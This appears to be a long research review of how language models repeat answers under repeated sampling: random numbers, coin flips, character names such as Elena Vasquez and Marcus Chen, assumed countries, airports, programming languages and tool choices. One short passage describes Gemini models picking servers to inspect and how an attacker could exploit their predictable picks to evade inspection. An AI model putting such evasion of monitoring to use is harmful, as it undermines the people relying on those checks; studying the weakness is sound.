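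A set of 100 American opinion survey questions tests a model's knowledge better than asking it to describe a distribution that the prompt has just stated, because the survey prompt doesn't include the answer. GPT-4o's direct estimate of how the public had answered was closer to the real results (a total variation distance of 0.22) than its pooled answers in the role of 100 different people (0.46). So the model knows more about the variety of human opinion than its narrow role-played answers suggest.

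Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to convert it into a digit. Qwen3-8B then passed the chi-square test, which it had failed badly when it picked digits without a random number in the prompt.

### Wording, order and language

Small changes to a request can alter both the most common answer and how often the model gives it. When Żatuchin asked Grok 4.5 for "six different random numbers", the most common set made up 8% of 50 answers. When he asked for "six lottery numbers" from the same range, the most common set made up 72%.

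The order of the options matters too. Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", and the models favoured "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the models favoured "left" and "right". In both cases the favoured words were third or fourth in the list. An attacker could exploit this kind of bias. In another test, Gemini models had to choose which of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal probability so that their choices would be unpredictable. An attacker who struck the least inspected server would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% if the models had chosen evenly.

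Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar preference for the third position. They tested seven models on 200 arbitrary choices, half of them with images, and put each choice to each model 50 times with reasoning off. Most of the models favoured C when offered four blank options labelled A to D. When the researchers replaced the labels with Greek letters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose γ 86% of the time in one task. They attribute this to how often γ appears in scientific writing, but γ is also the third Greek letter, so position could explain the result equally well.

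The same benchmark includes a coin flip in four languages. The table gives the share of whichever side came up more often:

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
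| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

A fair coin gives between 18 and 32 heads in about 97% of runs of 50 flips, so a share of up to 64% for either side could be chance, but much larger shares are unlikely to be. Gemini's results looked fair in Spanish, but in Chinese it gave the same side every time. Claude gave tails almost every time in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French.

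The numbers models pick also vary with language. In Coronado-Blázquez's test at a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 from the range 1 to 10 in every English call, but in only 57% of French calls and 34% of Japanese ones. When Zheng and colleagues asked for an integer from −10 to 10, Kimi K2.5 gave a fairly wide spread of answers in English and a single number in Chinese. Most models in that test tended to pick 3, 7, −3 or −7.

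Four-digit PINs seem to be an exception. The benchmark scores the spread of answers with

$$RI = \frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answer $k$ and $K$ is the number of options. A single repeated answer scores 0 and a perfectly even spread scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept repeating one PIN, but most models scored above 0.87 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.99, which Zheng and colleagues call near-perfect uniformity.

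Fifty draws are too few to establish that for 10,000 possible PINs. Even fifty different PINs would score only 0.42 by this formula, so the published scores must use a smaller denominator. If it was $\ln 50$, the highest value that 50 draws can reach, a source limited to 1,000 of the PINs would also score about 0.99. The scores do show that these models seldom repeated a PIN, in contrast to the lottery tickets. This may be partly because small variations multiply. A model that used only five digits in each position could produce 625 PINs.

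### Do models copy human number habits?

Like Leslie, Coronado-Blázquez thinks that models pick numbers as people do because they learned from human writing. He cites Benford's law, which says that 1 is the most common leading digit in many collections of data. A model that reproduced the overall frequency of numbers should therefore mostly answer 1, but the models he tested hardly ever did. He concludes that they learned from passages in which people choose numbers at random.

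The argument counts against overall frequency as the explanation, but many other kinds of text could still be the source. The number 42 is famous because of a joke in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often described 42 and 73 as well-known choices. A model could learn such associations from jokes, programming examples or other models' answers without seeing many real human picks.

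The models' favourite numbers only partly match people's. Ansari compared 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. When the range was 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of the combinations, as it is among people. For 1 to 20, people are said to favour 17, but it was the favourite in only two combinations, while 14 was the favourite in twelve. For 1 to 100, the most frequent favourite was 42, whereas a YouTube survey of about 200,000 people, cited by Coronado-Blázquez, found that people tended to choose 7, 37, 73 and 77.

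Kubovy and Psotka thought people rule out endpoints, midpoints and even numbers. Ansari's tuned models almost never returned an endpoint, but they did not avoid midpoints, and their usual answer from 1 to 5 was 3. They consistently favored odd numbers only in the range up to 100.

Those models also avoided round numbers, especially multiples of 10. People may well do the same, since multiples of 10 were the least popular choices in the YouTube survey, though Ansari treats the habit as having no counterpart in the human research he cites.

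Models therefore probably learn many of the numbers they pick, such as 7, 37 and 73, and some of the ones they avoid, from human text. That doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls, or why DeepSeek V3.2 favours 1. Comparing languages could test the explanation better if researchers asked French, Chinese and English speakers the same questions as the models. Without those human figures, a change of favourite between languages could reflect either culture or different training text.

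### Why counting answers cannot locate the cause

Some causes of repetition lie outside the model, because repeated sampling measures the whole service. Żatuchin points out that a provider might store answers to repeated prompts and reuse them, which would produce identical tickets whatever the model's probabilities were. He didn't check for this. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, the models correctly called a random number function, but the results still repeated, probably because the system started the generator from the same seed each time. Telling the models to seed it with the current time helped.

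Varying the temperature gives some evidence of whether the sampler causes the uneven choices. Gu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2 and Qwen3's digits remained clearly uneven, so a low setting wasn't the main cause. But this test works only if the setting takes effect. When Coronado-Blázquez tested choices from 1 to 5, the results closest to a fair draw came from Llama 3.1 at 0.1, his lowest temperature. Lowering the temperature should concentrate one-token answers on fewer numbers, so the software may have ignored the setting. Computing the probabilities directly, as Ansari did for open models, avoids the problem.

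Even without these problems, counting answers would not show which stage of training produced a favourite. Favourites shared by different companies' models are no easier to trace. When asked for a lottery ticket, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 both most often pick 7, 14, 23, 31, 42 and 48. Both may have learned it from the same web pages, or one may have learned it from text the other wrote.

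## Repeated sampling of character names across models and versions

When a story request doesn't specify the characters' names, language models repeatedly use a few names, and the most common ones differ between companies' models. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested nine versions of Anthropic's Claude, ten of OpenAI's GPT and one of Google's Gemini. They used 30 prompts that asked for one fictional expert, such as a marine biologist or the lead author of an invented paper, and 30 that asked for two people who work together. Some models also received 30 prompts asking for three people.

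| Model family | Most typical name | Highest rate, one person | Usual partner | Highest rate, both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | – |

The Claude and GPT rates come from whichever version used the name most, so they overstate how often a typical version does.

### Names that arrive together

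A pair of names is better evidence of a model's habits than a single name. Real people are called Elena Vasquez, and a human novelist could easily think of the name. Suppose a writer inventing two scientists has a 1 in 5,000 chance of using that name and the same chance of using Marcus Chen. If the two choices are independent, the writer would use both in one of every 25 million stories on average. Claude Sonnet 4 used both in 23% of its answers.

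How often two names appear together is also evidence about why they recur. If a model picked each name independently, it would produce both only as often as their individual rates imply. If it produces them together more often, writing one name probably makes it more likely to write the other, which it could have learned from documents that contain both.

Brzozowski and Chung report that the names occur together far more often than chance would produce, but their most prominent example doesn't show this. When asked for two people, Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 60% of answers and Marcus Chen in 30%, so if it chose them independently, both would appear in 18%. Both appeared in 23%, which is seven answers instead of the expected 5.4, and chance alone would produce at least seven about 19% of the time. The evidence is better for all nine Claude versions together, whose answers contained both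 names 26 times, about twice the expected 13. Some of that excess could come from the prompts, because both names may be more common in thrillers than in grant proposals.

Claude Opus 4 often added a third person, Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo. All three characters appeared together in 20% of its answers to the prompts for three people, but never in Sonnet 4's answers. Both models have the date 14 May 2025 in their version names, so one company's models can have different default characters at the same time.

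### Did Anthropic suppress the names?

Older versions of Claude had other favourites. In an informal test, *The Eleanor Chen Effect*, most runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the hero of a story about AI and grief that name or a close variant. Elena Rodriguez, whom Brzozowski had already found in models fine-tuned on Claude's writing, appeared in 16% of Opus 4's answers about one expert and had disappeared by late 2025. Brzozowski and Chung argue that Anthropic then actively suppressed Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen when it released new versions. These are their figures, in order of release:

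| Claude version | Elena Vasquez, one person | Both names, two people |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

*The Ghost Couple* describes the fall in Elena Vasquez's rate as monotonic, but the rate went back up to 30% with Opus 4.5. The rate for the pair fell more steadily. The paper also gives Sonnet 4's rate for Elena Vasquez as 66%, 67% and, elsewhere in the text, 73%. The first two figures are the same 20 answers out of 30, rounded differently.

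Thirty answers leave a lot of uncertainty. A count of 20 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 81%, nine out of 30 with 17% to 48%, and two out of 30 with 2% to 21%. Sonnet 4 clearly used the name more than most later versions did, but many of the differences among those later versions could be chance. The largest single drop, between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, is unlikely to be a correction that Anthropic made between releases, because the two models have the same date. The Sonnet models fell sharply, from 66% to 6%. The Opus models went from 30% to 16%, back to 30%, then to 23% and 10%, which is a much less convincing decline.

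Brzozowski and Chung cite no statement from Anthropic. The rates could also have fallen because the company changed its fine-tuning examples for an unrelated reason. Their tables cover only names they had chosen beforehand, so a new favourite could have taken over without appearing there. They mention that the first name Priya displaced Elena in later versions, but give no rate for Priya.

Larger samples show that newer versions of Claude vary their names more. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Benji Smith (2026) asked five versions for a random first name about 37,500 times in total, half for men and half for women. Sonnet 4.5's answers were as varied as if each had been picked at random from about 22 equally likely names. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the equivalent was about 79 names. Smith could not say whether Anthropic had changed the training deliberately.

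The same experiment shows how much a name's rate depends on the request. Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" all 100 times when Smith asked for a random male name, although Brzozowski and Chung found Marcus Chen in only 6% of its answers about a single expert. Smith also asked for a name from any culture in history and told the models to imagine a uniform distribution. Sonnet 4.5 then answered "Amara" to all 105 requests for a woman's name, so the instruction had replaced Western favourites with a single name that suggests diversity. Putting four random English words before the request helped more, producing nearly 800 different names across the models, compared with 288 without a prefix.

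Jochen Voss (2026), in *AI Names*, asked Sonnet 4.5 for a name for a character in a novel and changed only the description, with 100 requests for each:

| Character | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A software developer | Marcus Chen | 100% |
| The protagonist's wife | Eleanor | 80% |
| A woman living in York | Eleanor Hartley | 50% |
| A spaceship pilot | Kira Voss | 31% |
| A travelling wizard | Aldric Wayfarer | 18% |
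| A plumber | Mario Castellano | 17% |
| The protagonist | Mara Chen | 11% |

This version named every software developer Marcus Chen, but never used the name in response to Brzozowski and Chung's 30 prompts for one expert, most of which asked for scientists or other academics. A low rate in one set of prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model's developer has removed a name. Counting full names can also hide repetition, since half of the 100 women from York were Eleanor Hartley but all of them were called Eleanor.

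### From stories to web pages and academic records

People publish what these models write, including the default names. Brzozowski and Chung found Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together on invented staff pages, in customer testimonials, on a volcano education site and in self-published novels. On Zenodo, CERN's research repository, they found 1,655 records of papers from two journals that do not exist. The listed publication dates were between 2020 and 2023, but nearly all the registration timestamps were from March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. The researchers stress that they searched by journal title, not by name, but they chose those titles because the journals had already appeared in their collection of papers with such authors. Later models may learn the names from these pages, which would make it harder to tell where a default started.

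### The chance that two characters share a name

Finding out whether a model's naming has become more varied requires a measure that doesn't depend on choosing names in advance, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* provides one. Mozo Quesada and two colleagues at the University of Málaga collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each main story had to include, in a fixed order, five items given as pictures or words. The researchers count the same model with and without image input or reasoning as separate models, so their 20 models are variants of 11.

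Their measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If $c_i$ of the $N$ named characters have name $i$, this collision rate is

$$C=\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten characters include four called Elara, three called Leo and three with names that each appear once. Of the 90 ordered ways to pick two characters, 12 give two Elaras and six give two Leos, so the collision rate is 18/90, or 20%. Picking names at random from five equally likely options would give the same rate.

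When the models named characters freely, the average collision rate was 7.3%, equivalent to an even draw from about 14 names. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.4% to 18.8%. On average, a model's most common name went to 21% of its named characters.

These stories also give reason to doubt that each company's models have their own names. Elara was the most common name in the English stories overall and usually the most common in those by Qwen models, while GPT-5.4 Nano favoured Mira. The full name Elara Voss may still point to a GPT model in some settings, but Elara alone is weak evidence of which company's model wrote a story.

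### What happens when a user bans the favourites

The Málaga researchers gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. They then split the collision rate into the part from known favourites, which had made up at least 2% of the model's characters before the ban, and the part from all other names. The averages below leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named characters when it wasn't given the list.

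| | Known favourites | Other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| 20 names banned | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

New favourites appeared after the ban. Gemma 3 27B, which had used Tiber 68 times in about 200 stories, used Hemlock 44 times. Ministral 3 14B, which had used Elias 30 times, used Veyra 42 times.

Part of the reason is rescaling, which could also explain why GPT-4o moved to 37 when told not to pick 42. If the banned names made up 75% of the total and the model otherwise chose as before, each remaining name would become four times as likely, so a name at 2% would rise to 8%. The ban would not make the remaining names any more equally likely.

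Adding a list of forbidden names to the prompt also changes the request. Llama 3.3 70B gave proper names to only about 30 characters without the list, but with it the model used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times, and its collision rate rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. The researchers suggest that the list made naming seem important. Rescaling alone could not have produced so many new named characters. In the English stories, the average share of characters whose first names appear in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%, and many of the replacements were invented.

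The study's abstract says that lists "do not remove" the repetition, which is too strong. The total collision rate fell by more than three quarters, and the increase among other names offset only about 18% of the fall among known favourites. A vague instruction to avoid clichéd names raised the collision rate slightly on average, though the change was small enough to be due to chance.

The most effective method separated naming from writing. The model wrote a story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. Picking among these sets lowered the average collision rate to 0.8%. Adding a record of names already used, and rejecting those that were too common, lowered it to 0.4%. Without such a record, Qwen 3.5 9B called 9% to 12% of its characters Elara throughout 209 stories.

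### Language, images and reasoning

The models' favourite names change with the language of the story. Elara accounted for 18% of named characters in English but only 5% in Spanish, and Gemma used the name Tiber almost only in English. Leo was the most common name in Spanish and French, and Elias in German. On average, the lists of the 50 most common names in two languages shared only about nine names, so a list of names to avoid in English would miss most of the repetition in another language.

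How often a name appears in the stories differs from how common it is among people. Leo was the most common name in both the French stories and the French birth register, but it made up 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births. In the other three languages, none of the five most common character names was among the five most common registered names.

Giving the five story items as pictures instead of words reduced repetition in some models. Qwen 3.5 9B's collision rate fell from 13.5% to 1.4%, and Qwen 3.6 35B's fell from 15.1% to 6.5%. Ministral's fell only slightly, from 3.2% to 2.6%, and Gemma's stayed at about 9%. The researchers suggest that pictures tie a story to more concrete details. Each rate comes from a single run of about 200 stories, so the smaller differences may not recur.

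In the four models tested both with and without reasoning before writing, the collision rate was 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher with reasoning. A model can consider several names while reasoning and still choose its usual one, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with numbers.

### Sound, tokens and training text

Laura Wattenberg, a naming expert who made Elara her 2025 Name of the Year, has suggested that sound helps explain which names become defaults. VICE's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI* describes Elara as soft and "vowel-forward". Many of the names models pick most often sound alike, such as Elara, Elena and Elias, or Mira, Mara and Maya. People seem to like the sound. According to Nameberry, US births of girls named Elara rose from 32 in 2015 to 177 in 2022, before chatbots could have had much influence. They reached 275 in 2025, when the name still ranked only 942nd nationally.

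This evidence is suggestive at best. A text model learns from spelling, and names that sound alike usually share letters and tokens. To isolate the effect of sound, a researcher would have to compare names that are equally common in the training text. Sound also does little to explain Hemlock, or why Marcus Chen so often appears with Elena Vasquez.

The token-efficiency explanation has even less support. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Michael Wagner noticed that Claude kept inventing a "Dr. Sarah Chen" and attributed this to RLHF and the efficient use of tokens. The idea is presumably that a name made of one or two common tokens is easier to produce than one made of several. For example, a three-token name with a 70% probability at each step would have a total probability of 34%. But the later tokens of a familiar name can be almost certain once the model has written its beginning, so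 a longer name need not be much less likely. Wagner's observation concerned one name and involved no systematic test. Llama's 78 uses of Zorvath, which is unlikely to be a single token, also show that a name can dominate without being short in tokens.

There is more evidence that the names come from training text, though most of it is indirect. Guillaume Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 descriptions of science fiction books, according to Brzozowski and Chung's summary of his work. That could help explain why Gemini often uses the surname, but he did not find Aris Thorne as a fixed full name. Repeated mentions in a small public dataset also do not show that Gemini learned the name there.

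Max Read (2025), in *Who is Elara Voss?*, found no character or real person with that full name before 2023. He points to Lilian Voss in *World of Warcraft* and Elara Dorne in *Star Wars: The Old Republic*. Both games have a lot of fan writing online. He also cites users who examined Google's Gemma and found that its internal processing of character names was closely linked to text about *World of Warcraft*. This makes the game a plausible influence but doesn't show that removing its text from training would remove the name. Read suggests that models may also have learned the name from one another's output. He expected the next generation of models to drop it, but Elara was still the most common name in the Málaga researchers' English stories from mid-2026.

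A name's overall frequency in training text cannot be the full explanation. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found that Elias, the lighthouse keeper in many models' stories, is uncommon in books, on the web and even in one open model's post-training data. Where a name appears may matter more. A model could learn from a few examples to name a software developer in a novel Marcus Chen, even if the name is rare elsewhere. This would fit Voss's results and the tendency of certain names to occur together.

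## Repeated sampling of countries, places and software tools

Any number between 1 and 10 is as good as another, but countries, airports and programming languages differ in size, fame and usefulness. Frequent picks of the United States or Python may reflect a bias from training or a sensible guess about what the user wants. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs a baseline, the share of picks each option would get from an unbiased model.

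### Naming a country or a city

The Prompt Index's *AI Geography Explained* describes an experiment in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for a country 200 times with each of two nearly identical requests, at a temperature of 0.3. The model answered Japan 168 times to "Name a country, please" and Canada 104 times to "Please name a country".

The low temperature exaggerates these preferences. If Japan had shared all the answers with one other country, a split of 84% to 16% at a temperature of 0.3 would correspond to about 62% to 38% at a temperature of 1. That is still far more than Japan would get in an even draw from the 193 members of the United Nations (about 0.5%) or a draw weighted by population (about 1.5%). Japan's size and fame can't fully explain the result, because the result also depends on where the user puts "please".

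Models also concentrate on a few cities. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Gemma-3-27B-it gave its top four cities 74% of the probability. After the researchers trained it to draw numbers from mathematical distributions, the share of the top four fell to 15% or 24%, depending on the method. This training was not about cities, so the model could evidently already name many others.

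*Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023) notes that researchers who work from probabilities must also allow for countries with more than one name, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom".

### The country a model assumes

People often ask questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" without naming a country, even though the answer depends on it. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) put 44 such questions to 32 models in 12 languages. In the eleven languages other than English, 50% of responses included the answer for the United States. The expected figure was 26%, based on how often the US answer is also correct in a country where people speak the language. For example, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States.

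Much of the gap comes from responses that list several countries. The measure counts the US answer whenever it appears, so a model that listed every country's answer would score 100% without favouring any of them. The model added the American answer to the correct local one in 17.5% of responses, and replaced the local answer with it in only 6.5%. Tuned models included the US answer more often than their base models did, and this increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in the number of answers they listed. Choosing the United States as the extra example is still a preference, but it does much less harm than replacing the local answer, which could give someone the wrong emergency number.

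Among countries that share a language, the models favoured more populous ones. In Spanish, they overrepresented Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States, and underrepresented Honduras and Bolivia. Mor-Lan and colleagues' description of the models as "demographic probability engines" seems too strong. On their scale, a country scores 1 if it appears as often as equal treatment would predict, and a tenfold larger population raised a country's score by only 0.19. This is much closer to equal shares than to population shares, although answers shared by several countries also pull the scores together.

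Which country a model assumes can depend more on the language of the question than on where the model's developer is based. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short topics, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", in English and Chinese. Claude Haiku 4.5 never assumed American rules when prompted in Chinese, and Qwen3-8B never assumed Chinese rules when prompted in English. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the script itself hinted at mainland China.

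Without a system prompt, most answers in English compared several countries or stayed general. When a system prompt demanded a single answer, 74.5% of answers in English used American rules and 53.3% of answers in Chinese used China's. The demand didn't always make models commit to a country. When Chinese companies' models were prompted in Chinese, the share of answers using China's rules fell from 62% without a system prompt to 46% with the demand.

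*LUCid* (2026) likewise reports that models mostly assumed a Western setting when a question depended on an unstated location. *The Culture Within* (2026) found signs of this default inside a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model by comparing their internal states with and without a named country. With no country named, the models behaved as if the country were the United States. The more a country's name changed the internal state, the more it improved the answers, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

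### How the baseline changes the verdict

Wang and Suresh's single-answer test shows how much depends on the baseline. Of the English answers that settled on one country, 82% used American rules. Whether that is too many depends on which countries the users might live in and how much weight each country gets:

| Baseline | Expected US share | Verdict on 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the US, UK, Canada, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand | 17% | Almost five times too high |
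| Population of the same six countries | 70% | Slightly too high |
| Population of the six countries and India | 18% | More than four times too high |

Most Indians don't speak English, so a realistic figure for these seven countries probably lies between the last two rows. The best baseline would be where the people who send such questions live, which mainly the companies running the chatbots can know. Frequency in text could be another baseline. Wang and Suresh point out that a disproportionate amount of English web text comes from American contexts, so a model could reproduce its training text faithfully and still look biased when compared with population.

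Matching the right baseline would not necessarily help users. Suppose they were spread across the six countries in proportion to population. A model that always assumed the United States would be right for 70% of them. A model that picked each country $i$ with a probability equal to its population share $p_i$ would be right less often:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \approx 0.52$$

It would be right for only 52% because it would often guess a smaller country for an American. A lopsided default can therefore be the best available guess, though asking where the user lives would be better.

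### Travel destinations

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 300 US airports, a departure airport, and a traveller's age and education. They asked the models for the traveller's plans for the next 12 months, with a probability for each destination.

For departures from Indianapolis, they also asked Llama 3.3 70B for one destination at a time. It picked Chicago O'Hare in all 300 calls at a temperature of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it picked O'Hare in 97% of calls and Midway, Chicago's other main airport, in the rest. Its stated distributions were far broader, covering about 35 airports, and the top five had 58% of the probability at the lower temperature and 46% at the higher one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports the same kind of gap between the distributions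 models can describe and the answers they give one call at a time.

Huang and colleagues did not compare either set of answers with real journeys, so their study doesn't show whether the broader distributions are more accurate. The baseline from travel records would depend on what was counted. Counting passengers on each flight would favour O'Hare, where many people change planes, while counting final destinations would not. The prompt for the stated distributions told the model to ignore connections. O'Hare is less than 200 miles from Indianapolis, a distance many people would drive, so the single picks probably reflect the airport's prominence more than demand for flights to Chicago.

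The models also disagreed with one another, so their stated distributions cannot all be accurate. The versions of Llama with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of 20 traveller profiles. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. Their evidence is clear for the smallest Llama model but less clear for the two larger ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between those two, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, was 0.36, only slightly more than the 0.33 from changing the traveller's age. Changing the age also changes more than the wording, since people of different ages may well travel to different places.

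### Programming languages and libraries

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks that did not name a language. The tasks came from six standard collections, and the models, all from 2024 or earlier, used Python for 90% to 97% of them. Python's share was much lower in one collection, whose reference solutions are in Java. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 54% of the tasks in that collection and Python for 39%, perhaps because descriptions written with Java in mind contain hints.

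Python is a reasonable choice for a short exercise, so the researchers also described five projects for which they considered it a poor fit. They asked each model for the initial code 100 times per project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. GPT-4o-mini wrote a low-latency trading platform in Python every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java in 63% of its answers to the same request, C++ in 30% and Python in 7%.

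Popularity is a more natural baseline here than equal shares, because few users could maintain code in an obscure language. Twist and colleagues note that Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, until 2024. They argue that an even sample of GitHub would produce a more balanced mix of languages, and suspect that model developers favoured Python when choosing training text or during post-training. This is plausible, but the mix of languages across all code may be the wrong comparison. Models could have learned which language to use for a short task from tutorials and forum answers, where Python may be much more common. For a similar reason, the overall frequency of numbers in text was a poor guide to models' random picks.

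Comparing the default with the models' own advice is a better test of whether it is sensible. When the researchers asked for a ranking of languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The models usually didn't rank Python highly for these projects, but they often wrote the code in it. That might suit a user who wants a quick prototype, but not one who needs a fast trading system.

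The same models also relied on a few well-known libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. When the prompt asked for an external library without naming one, they used NumPy, a library for numerical work, on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so NumPy wasn't necessarily a mistake. For a web server, 88% of responses used the older library Flask and 9% used FastAPI, which was gaining GitHub stars much faster. By that measure the models were behind the trend, but an older library may be safer for a beginner.

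### Interchangeable tools

An AI agent acts through external tools, such as a weather service, and several services often do the same job. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five equivalent services, with 100 user requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once. The table shows the average total variation distance from equal shares, first for the services and then for the positions in the list. The maximum possible distance is 0.8.

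| Model | Services | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Models tended to choose by list position when no service stood out. Developers can cancel that effect by shuffling the list, but a preference for a particular service would remain. Most of the newer models favoured the same services.

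The services' descriptions strongly influenced these preferences. When the researchers scrambled every description along with the notes on each service's inputs, 45% of Gemini's choices moved to a different service. Scrambling only the favourite's description moved 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved 34%. Changing the names had a smaller and less consistent effect. All these results are averages, and the effects differed greatly between groups of services.

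Models tended to choose the service whose description best matched the request, which is often what a user would want. Equivalent services can also differ in price, speed and reliability, so although equal shares would be fair to competing companies, a user may be better off if the agent always calls the service that works best. But similarity to the request and the six other features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each service. The researchers' remedy is to have a small model list the suitable services and then pick one at random.

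The researchers also tested whether extra training text could create a preference. After they trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens filled with details about one service, that service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, a more than twentyfold increase. This was still below the 20% that an equal split would have given it. To tell whether a stage of training created a preference, a researcher therefore needs to know what the model chose before that stage.

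## Comparing models before and after tuning

Many developers of open models publish the base model along with the tuned one. Researchers can give both models the same underdetermined choice to see how post-training as a whole changed the answers. To find out which stage caused the changes, they also need the versions in between, which only a few developers publish.

Ansari made the most precise comparison of this kind for numbers. It covers 15 pairs of models from five developers, and no model has more than 8 billion parameters.

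### Computing the probability of an answer

Ansari calculated how likely each model was to reply with a given number, so he didn't have to ask repeatedly and count. For each spelling $v$ of an integer $n$, with or without a leading space, he multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there, then added the results:

$$P(n)=\sum_{v}\Big[\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{prompt},\,v_{<i})\Big]\,P(\text{stop}\mid \text{prompt},\,v)$$

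Some probability always goes to replies other than a bare number, such as a sentence that starts with "Sure". Ansari divided each $P(n)$ by the total for all valid integers, which gives the model's preferences when it answers with a bare number. He left out models for which that total was below 10%. Otherwise, a base model from Mistral would have looked like the most even model, although it gave a bare number less than 3% of the time.

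The result has no sampling error. If a model gives a number a probability of 0.1%, a researcher will usually not see it in 100 calls, but the calculation gives its exact probability. To check the method, Ansari sampled 5,000 answers from one small model. The model's most likely number had a calculated probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the sample.

### Fifteen pairs, all less even after tuning

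The table shows each model's most likely number and its total variation distance from an even draw between 1 and 30. The maximum distance is 0.967.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Default, base | Default, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 |
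| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 12 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 17 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 |
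| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

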